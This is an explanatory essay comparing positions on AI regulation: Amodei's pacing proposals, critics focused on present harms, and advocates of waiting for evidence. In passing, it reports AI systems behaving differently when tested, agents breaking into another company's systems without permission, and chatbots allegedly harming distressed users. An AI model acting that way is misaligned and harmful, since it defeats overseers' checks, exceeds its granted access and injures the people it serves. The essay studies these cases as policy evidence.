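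In Stanton's article, Amodei argues that even if most companies behave perfectly, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he describes a six-week delay in training as "very substantial" because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Karpf (2026), one of Amodei's sharper critics, agrees about the incentives and, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an open race between a few unrestrained companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

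Amodei thinks a company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This plausibly explains how cheap, visible practices spread, but it is harder to imagine a rival giving up months of sales because it lost a few job candidates.

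This argument for acting now depends less on forecasts than any of the others. It would hold even if AI were advancing slowly, as long as safety cost money and buyers couldn't easily judge it. Its main limitation is that an American law doesn't bind a Chinese developer.

### If-then commitments

People who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous may still disagree by decades about when. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, suggested a way they could still agree on what to do. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily extract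 that help and that thieves couldn't steal the model.

People can accept this promise whether they expect such a model next spring or in 20 years. Until a model meets the condition, the promise requires little beyond testing. If one meets it soon, the safeguards will be in place on time, without anyone first having to win the argument about dates.

The commitment shifts the disagreement, however, to how to test for the ability and how close to the threshold is too close. People also have to trust whoever runs the test. And the promised safeguard may not exist yet. Developers know how to improve a filter for dangerous biological questions, but nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system much smarter than humans will do what people want. A company that promises to have that safeguard ready is in effect promising to stop, and it may not have thought of it that way when it signed.

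### From transparency to mandatory testing

Amodei's 2026 proposals show how supporters of early guardrails change their demands as they become more alarmed. He began the year by asking for transparency laws first. In June, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought future AI might help someone make biological weapons or might itself act against people, but didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law at that time would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

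He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, it can easily end up spending 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while discovering serious risks that weren't on the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy, so he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

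A transparency law avoids much of this problem because it requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents without dictating those procedures. Legislators can use the disclosures to write better rules later. Anthropic backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

By June he thought the time for transparency alone had passed. The main reason he gave was Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities had made the risks to banks and infrastructure "undeniable" in his view. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI autonomy perhaps not long after. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers:

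- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas. The testers might work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

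AI testing is less mature than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations, and they largely agree on what makes a wing safe. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested. The comparison is a better guide to who should decide whether a system is safe. An airline can't certify its own plane just because it is in a hurry, and Amodei wanted the same to hold for AI companies.

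Amodei also wanted to limit the power to block models to those four dangers, partly to stop officials from using it against companies they disliked. Under his proposal, the government could not block a model for discriminating against job applicants. He discussed job losses too, but proposed to address them separately, through better statistics, tax incentives to keep staff, and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job.

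In the same essay, he said that the most powerful systems might one day need controls more like those on nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Mowshowitz listed it in *AI #173* as "another soft-pedaling essay". Amodei asked for considerably more about three months later.

### Pacing in three steps

Two things had changed his mind by September, as he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He feared this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

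The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this, and it is best read as a worried expert's guess. But he named a specific danger and a timeframe, so people will be able to check his guess by September 2027.

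He proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. First, a company would give embedded evaluators from outside continuing, employee-like access so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify what each side does.

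June's testing regime would have judged models one at a time. Pacing also addresses speed, on the theory that each model could pass its tests while the field as a whole moved too fast for anyone to understand what was happening. Embedded evaluators make the rest enforceable because they let people from outside the company check whether it is keeping a promise to go slowly.

Amodei based the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors get results because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator whom a company has invited in has no similar backing. This is a fair criticism of the first step as Amodei proposed it in September. An evaluator without legal powers can still report what they find, which would have been useful at OpenAI before the break-in,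 but they can't make the company act.

### Why not in 2023?

The pause letter had asked for a slowdown three and a half years earlier. Amodei says the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying the dangers of advanced AI with them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes that if companies spent even an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

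He is probably right about laboratory research. Researchers who want to know why agents conspire to attack a company need agents that can do it. But the pause letter called for labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and for new regulators and a system of auditing. Amodei himself complained in June that governments are too slow to keep up. If so, it would have been valuable to start building those institutions in 2023, even with models too weak to teach researchers much.

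Six months would not have been enough to build a regulator, and nobody knew which dangers it would have to look for. But now, as then, by the time scientists can study a danger properly, it may be too late to start creating the agency meant to deal with it.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay moved from a plan for companies to an outline for legislation. Amodei's reasons were that everything was now happening faster and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wanted five things in the law:

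- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
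- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over internal use closes a gap in the June proposal, which covered model deployment. A rule about releases might not have applied to the July break-in, which happened during internal testing. Making embedded evaluators compulsory would also answer much of Karpf's objection, if the law penalized companies that obstructed them.

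The speed limit is the most original item. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable frontier model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. This would give staff and evaluators time to learn how the new model behaves before it is used to develop its successor. The company's researchers could keep using their older models in the meantime. AI companies have long used their models for mundane parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei doesn't want to ban that.

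It is uncertain how much this would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from wide ranges, and they rest on a model of something that has never happened. Still, they suggest that a 90-day wait doesn't simply add 90 days for each generation of models, probably because research continues during the wait.

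For the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would turn Karnofsky's idea into law. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector could enforce a cap by counting chips, without having to decide whether a model is safe, but the cap would also slow harmless research.

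Amodei also wanted any federal law to mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he said that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. These provisions matter for a law that leaves details until later, because states and courts can respond to harms that Congress didn't foresee.

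### A sum on acting early

These arguments favour acting early, but none shows that a particular early rule is worth having. That depends partly on how likely the rule is to fit the danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose a guardrail costs 1 unit and the harm it addresses would cost 100. There is a 5% chance that the harm comes before a later, better-informed rule could take effect, and a 30% chance that today's rule fits the danger, in which case it prevents the harm completely. The expected gain is 100 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 units, which is more than the cost, so acting now is worthwhile. If the chance of fit is only 10%, the expected gain falls to 0.5 units, and it is better to wait.

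With these costs, the rule breaks even when the two chances multiply to 1%:

| Chance that today's rule fits | Gain if the chance of early harm is 2% | Gain if it is 5% | Gain if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Slow lawmaking strengthens the case for early rules because the longer a later rule would take, the more likely the harm is to come first. The usual objection is that early rules may fit poorly, and Amodei's experience with his own company's policy suggests that the chance of a good fit can be low. A transparency law can be worthwhile despite those odds because it imposes little burden. If that burden is 0.2 units, the law needs only a 4% chance of preventing the harm to be worthwhile, and it also makes later rules more likely to fit.

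Amodei's change of mind between 2024 and June 2026 makes sense in these terms. He came to think both that serious harm was closer and that people could describe it well enough to write a suitable test. Someone who holds only the first belief should want faster research and better disclosure, but not necessarily an aviation-style regulator.

The calculation assumes that a rule which misses the danger wastes only its own cost. If a bad rule also took up another unit's worth of safety staff time, today's rule would need about a 33% chance of fitting the danger to break even, and the original example would fall short. The calculation also omits a possible benefit, since even a poorly fitting rule may train the inspectors who will run a better one.

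The answer also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, a 2% chance of fit is enough. People who are considering human extinction can put in a number so large that almost any rule passes, however unlikely it is to help. We can then no longer use the calculation to tell good rules from bad ones, and it is more useful to ask which rule is most likely to work.

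### Those who would stop

Some people who share Amodei's fears think his proposals are much too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Like Amodei's proposals, the statement left out most details, such as how to recognise forbidden research. But it put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Amodei's June proposal would let a model go ahead unless the authorities found its risks unacceptable. When nobody knows how to measure the risk, that difference could decide whether development goes ahead.

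Mowshowitz agrees that careful work can solve most problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. He objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that the same will be true of far stronger systems. He thinks the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top is "still woefully inadequate", and that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also pushes everyone else to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

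The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further and wants the companies to stop, even if they have to do it alone. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the 50 to 85, because Anthropic was willing to adopt only an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before people lose the ability to stop AI, and calculates that the company would give humanity 84 more days. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

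That principle is hard to reject as stated, but its effect depends on what competitors do. If they continued at the same speed, Anthropic's departure might gain little time and would leave the decisions to companies that worry less. If a leading company stopped and said publicly that its product might kill everyone, that might change what governments were willing to do. Häggström and others who support this course are betting on that change, but there is no good precedent for estimating it.

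In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The benefits are personal for him, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long pause could cause similar losses for many families, and people who want a pause should take those losses into account.

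Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about the third reason. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Lifland and his colleagues think that it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In terms of the sum, they give most of Amodei's guardrails little chance of fitting the worst danger, though they support several anyway. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

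On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added "we should try" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He thought it more realistic that democracies would slow down while using export controls to hold China back, and that the Chinese Communist Party would limit AI because it saw AI as a threat to itself. He no longer seems to regard every pause as undesirable. He and Lifland would both seek an agreement with China, but Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious.

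## The case for putting present harms first

Amodei, Lifland and Häggström disagree about how far to slow AI down, but all three plan mainly for dangers that have not arrived yet. Other researchers and campaigners would start with the people AI is already hurting. The best known include Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who both answered the pause letter in 2023, and Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, takes a similar view, as does AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions.

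Critics who put present harms first differ over how seriously to take long-term risks. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss talk of AI doom as another form of hype. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to making hypothetical superintelligence the centre of policy. AlgorithmWatch's position is easier to defend because it doesn't require confidence that future systems will be harmless.

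### Victims, evidence and existing law

Unlike a catastrophe that has not occurred, a present harm has victims who can describe what happened to them, sue, complain to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Engineers can also change the product and see whether the complaints stop, and researchers can measure the harm again later, as Gao and colleagues in effect did when they gave the same hiring task to models from different years.

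Governments can often act on a present harm without passing a new law. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a framework that AI Now wrote with two other advocacy groups, put vigorous enforcement of existing laws first. Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before language models existed, and officials can enforce that ban without having to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji and three colleagues collected cases of AI products that failed at the job their makers sold them for. They wanted policymakers to ask whether a product works before debating its deeper ethics. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a company still has to check that its product works under the conditions in which people use it.

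People can also judge a company by how it handles the harms it already causes. If a company can't make a chatbot behave decently towards a suicidal teenager, it is hard to believe the company will control a much more capable system. Amodei drew the same inference when he cited some companies' negligence over the sexualization of children. Failure at an easier task is a bad sign for a harder one, but success is weaker evidence, because a company with good content filters may still be unable to control agents that look for ways around its rules.

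### Forecasts as grounds for rules

The group also distrusts forecasts, especially distant ones. Suppose a disaster requires ten events, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of all ten is about 11%, but it rises to about 35% if each event has a 90% chance. Nobody can reliably tell 80% from 90% for events without precedent, so two careful people who believe the same story can reach estimates that differ threefold. A forecast about next year's models needs fewer steps than one about 2040. Legislators who write a detailed rule for a distant danger may regulate something that never happens.

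Loi and colleagues add that the numbers in this debate look more scientific than they are. Estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 come from asking experts what they think, not from repeated trials like those used to estimate the chance that a coin lands heads. Some philosophers then multiply a small chance of extinction by the vast number of people who might live in the future, and the result outweighs anything that happens to people today. Loi and colleagues think this method decides the question in advance, because human rights aren't quantities that can be included in the calculation.

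That objection is a good one, but many people who fear advanced AI don't rely on the multiplication. Amodei expects powerful AI within years, and he worries about the deaths of people already alive. A danger may also arrive sooner than forecasters expect as well as later. Brundage and colleagues had little more than expert judgement to go on in 2018, and AI-run hacking has since arrived.

Loi and colleagues make a long-term forecast of their own. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer coordinate against existential threats, and they call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. That is also a subjective judgement about something without precedent. Their argument is a reason to distrust precise probabilities and detailed rules for remote dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers are small.

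### ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so that tiny share comes to 1.2 million people. OpenAI made similar estimates for two other kinds of distress, and tested its model on difficult conversations of each kind before and after an update that month:

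| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Test responses that met OpenAI's standards, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |

Some people belong in more than one row, and all the counts are rough because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 of a million users were suicidal, and software caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so the apparent share of suicidal users would be nearly double the real one. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people, and it warned that its estimates might change substantially.

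The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of faulty responses by 65–80%, but its announcement didn't give the original rate in ordinary use, so readers couldn't work out how many remained.

Families suing OpenAI have to show that ChatGPT caused harm in particular cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued over his death, alleging that the chatbot had become his suicide coach. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that by February 2026 a judge had ordered 13 cases over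 suicides and other mental health harms to be coordinated. The number of cases had risen to 33 by December.

In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says ChatGPT made Mathias believe that someone with his character would suffer. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the suit alleges the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. These claims come from one side, but if they are accurate, the safeguards failed him about six months after the October update.

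A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care, whereas people who sue over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that it is a product, and that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a defect in it.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are making many of the same claims that states had brought against Meta. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Existing law may therefore cover some of the newer dangers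 too, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Discriminatory decisions

Discrimination law is older and clearer, but the Workday case shows how slowly it can work. More than three years after Mobley sued, he has won only some preliminary rulings. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

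The case also shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. In a November filing that Bot Mutiny quotes, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the features. An employer might in turn blame the software. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

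The group is right that existing law covers many present harms, but that doesn't guarantee victims a remedy. New York City's bias audit law carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a penalty deters few companies if nobody looks for violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one.

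### Sexual and political deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. X first restricted image editing to paying customers and later announced a block on such edits. Since X could add the block within weeks, it could presumably have had it from the start.

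The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers part of the problem in the United States. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim still has to find the image and make the request.

Political deepfakes are a weaker example of an easily counted harm than sexual ones, because the damage depends on who believes them and what those people do next. A sexual deepfake injures a particular person whether or not anyone believes it. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news broadcast showed one candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won by a wide margin, so the video didn't decide the result, but nobody knows how many voters it misled.

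### How developers guard against these harms

OpenAI's work on distress shows how a developer can treat a present harm as an engineering problem. The company wrote detailed descriptions of good and bad responses, trained the model on them, measured the results and repeated the process. More than 170 clinicians helped, partly by writing ideal answers and rating the model's. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of the responses they rated, so some would object even to a model that followed OpenAI's rules perfectly.

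OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model. It has usage policies and software to detect violations, and it sends conversations that show signs of acute distress to models better suited to handle them, as OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* explains. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, and they receive an alert if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI also uses a model to estimate users' ages, so that people who seem to be under 18 get stricter protections even if they haven't given their age.

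OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that adults can nominate someone for the company to contact in a crisis. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in less than an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message without details of the conversation, which protects the user's privacy. The option helps only people who nominated someone beforehand.

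OpenAI was already testing how new models handled suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests. OpenAI included both new tests in its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1, according to the model's system card, the company's report on its safety tests.

The tests have become more realistic since then. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate a long conversation with a person in distress, whose messages change according to the model's replies. In August, OpenAI published its first tests for users under 18. The following month, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included conversations in which no single message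 reveals that someone may intend harm, so the model has to notice the pattern.

Better tests don't guarantee better models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives results for the simulated self-harm conversations. The main new model broke OpenAI's safety policies in 9.9% of its messages, three times the June version's rate of 3.3%. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. That may have been reasonable, since the simulations were deliberately difficult and left out some of ChatGPT's other safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did at least as well as its predecessor on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. But OpenAI wrote the policies, designed the tests and decided what to release, and outsiders could not check the trials with real users.

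### The guardrails this group wants

The group's proposals respond mostly to weaknesses like these:

- Companies would be liable for harm that their products cause. They would then have a financial reason to fix a problem even if no regulator had noticed it.
- Independent auditors would examine AI systems. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues argued that auditors need guaranteed access to the systems and legal protection from retaliation by the companies they examine.
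- Workers would have more say over AI at work and better conditions when they label data for AI companies. People would also have more control over whether companies may train models on their writing, pictures and personal data.
- Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people would have duties of their own, such as checking for bias before they reject anyone.
- Developers and users of AI would assess its effects on fundamental rights, with help from the people affected. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for this.

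These measures don't depend on a date for superintelligence, and most have precedents in other industries. Duties at the point of use are especially valuable for discrimination, because the same model may treat applicants fairly in one task and unfairly in another, and a developer can't test every use that employers will invent. Such duties would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, however, since no customer was involved. Company frameworks, by contrast, leave out many present harms because they concentrate on a few catastrophic ones.

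### Harm that nobody can repair

The best reply to this group is that a harm nobody can repair may deserve priority even when it is unlikely. A court can order an employer to pay a rejected applicant, and a company can improve a biased model after researchers expose the bias. People can't learn from a mistake in the same way if it kills most of them or leaves AI systems permanently outside their control.

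Liability alone is a weak incentive to prevent harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a company worth 100 units runs a 1% risk of causing 10,000 units of damage. The expected damage is 100 units, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only 1 unit. It has almost no financial reason to spend 5 units on preventing the disaster, although society would gain if it did. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but for the largest harms somebody has to impose the safeguard beforehand, because a lawsuit afterwards would be too late.

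AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related case against labeling some dangers "speculative risk" and then giving them low priority. Loi and colleagues could fairly answer that any sufficiently terrible story would then take priority. Developers could limit this problem by requiring evidence that the mechanism behind a danger exists. Loss of control now meets that requirement in a mild form, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without permission. A danger that nobody has observed even on a small scale would need some other support before it displaced work on suicide or discrimination.

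The reply also changes how present harms should be ranked against each other. A lost salary is easier to replace than a life, so a developer who takes irreversibility seriously should give suicidal users more attention than their 0.15% share might suggest.

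## The case for waiting for evidence before writing new rules

Most of the people described so far want new legal duties, whether for developers of frontier models or employers who use hiring software. Others think legislators don't yet know enough to write such duties well. This view has shaped American federal policy since January 2025, and the people who hold it have little else in common. Officials in the Trump administration, investors and developers of open models mostly worry about what early rules would do to the industry. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have spent years criticising the industry's claims. They oppose strict controls on models because they expect AI to change the world slowly.

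### Mistaken guesses, small firms and China

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, summed up the position in the title of an essay, *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*.

The best argument for waiting is that mistaken guesses are harder to correct once they become rules. Legislators have to define what a rule covers, and they can only describe the AI they know. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models during negotiations. If the law had already passed, that correction would have been much harder.

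Rules also tend to burden small firms more. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 20% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a year, but 0.02% for one that spends $10 billion. Legislators can exempt small firms, but rules can also burden developers of open models, who can't recall or monitor a model once they publish it. A law that held them responsible for every later use would amount to a ban on publishing. Supporters of early rules see the inability to recall a model as a reason to act before release. The right approach should depend on how dangerous the particular model is, which legislators find hardest to judge.

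The argument about China is weaker as a general objection, because some rules slow companies down much more than others. Publishing a safety policy takes some staff time, whereas a licence that took a year to obtain could erase American companies' entire lead. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to complete security assessments before offering many chatbots to the public, though its officials care largely about political content.

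David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to benefit themselves. The other objections don't depend on whether companies are sincere.

In August 2025, Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the best models were performing about equally well. That was a fair description at the time. A year later, Amodei reported that AI was advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The leading American companies are still only a few months apart, so Sacks was right that the competition was close, but that was a poor reason to dismiss self-improvement.

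The administration has always taken some action. Its programme, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), consists mainly of tasks for the government itself, including testing frontier models for national security risks. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) called a full circle in 17 months.

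### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it exempted nearly every start-up. It was concerned with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had to:

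- write a safety plan and protect the model from theft before training it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for risky purposes. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

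Newsom's point about size applies well to harms that depend on how a model is used. A small model that rejects job applicants may do more damage than a huge one that drafts emails. His point is less convincing for the harms in SB 1047. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous however most customers use it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. If small models catch up, that is a reason to extend a law to them later, but a weak reason to exempt the large models that get there first.

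Newsom said in his veto message that he didn't want to wait for a catastrophe. He asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), to which Deborah Raji contributed, recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It left out the vetoed bill's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and duty to hold back an unreasonably risky model.

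Waiting is easier to defend when somebody uses the time, as California did. But the state went without the outside audits that would have started under SB 1047 in January 2026, about six months before the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on hacking tests.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish between inventing a more capable model, building useful products with it, getting people to adopt them, and reorganising work around them. Only the first step can move as fast as AI research. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign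 their buildings and retrain their workers.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted it widely before an independent study found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Experiences like that make hospitals and regulators more careful, which gives others time to find faults.

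Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. On their account, a very capable system becomes dangerous mainly when people give it the means to act. People can limit those means by giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, a "speculative" risk. They want research to reduce the uncertainty, but they don't think such a risk justifies drastic government controls.

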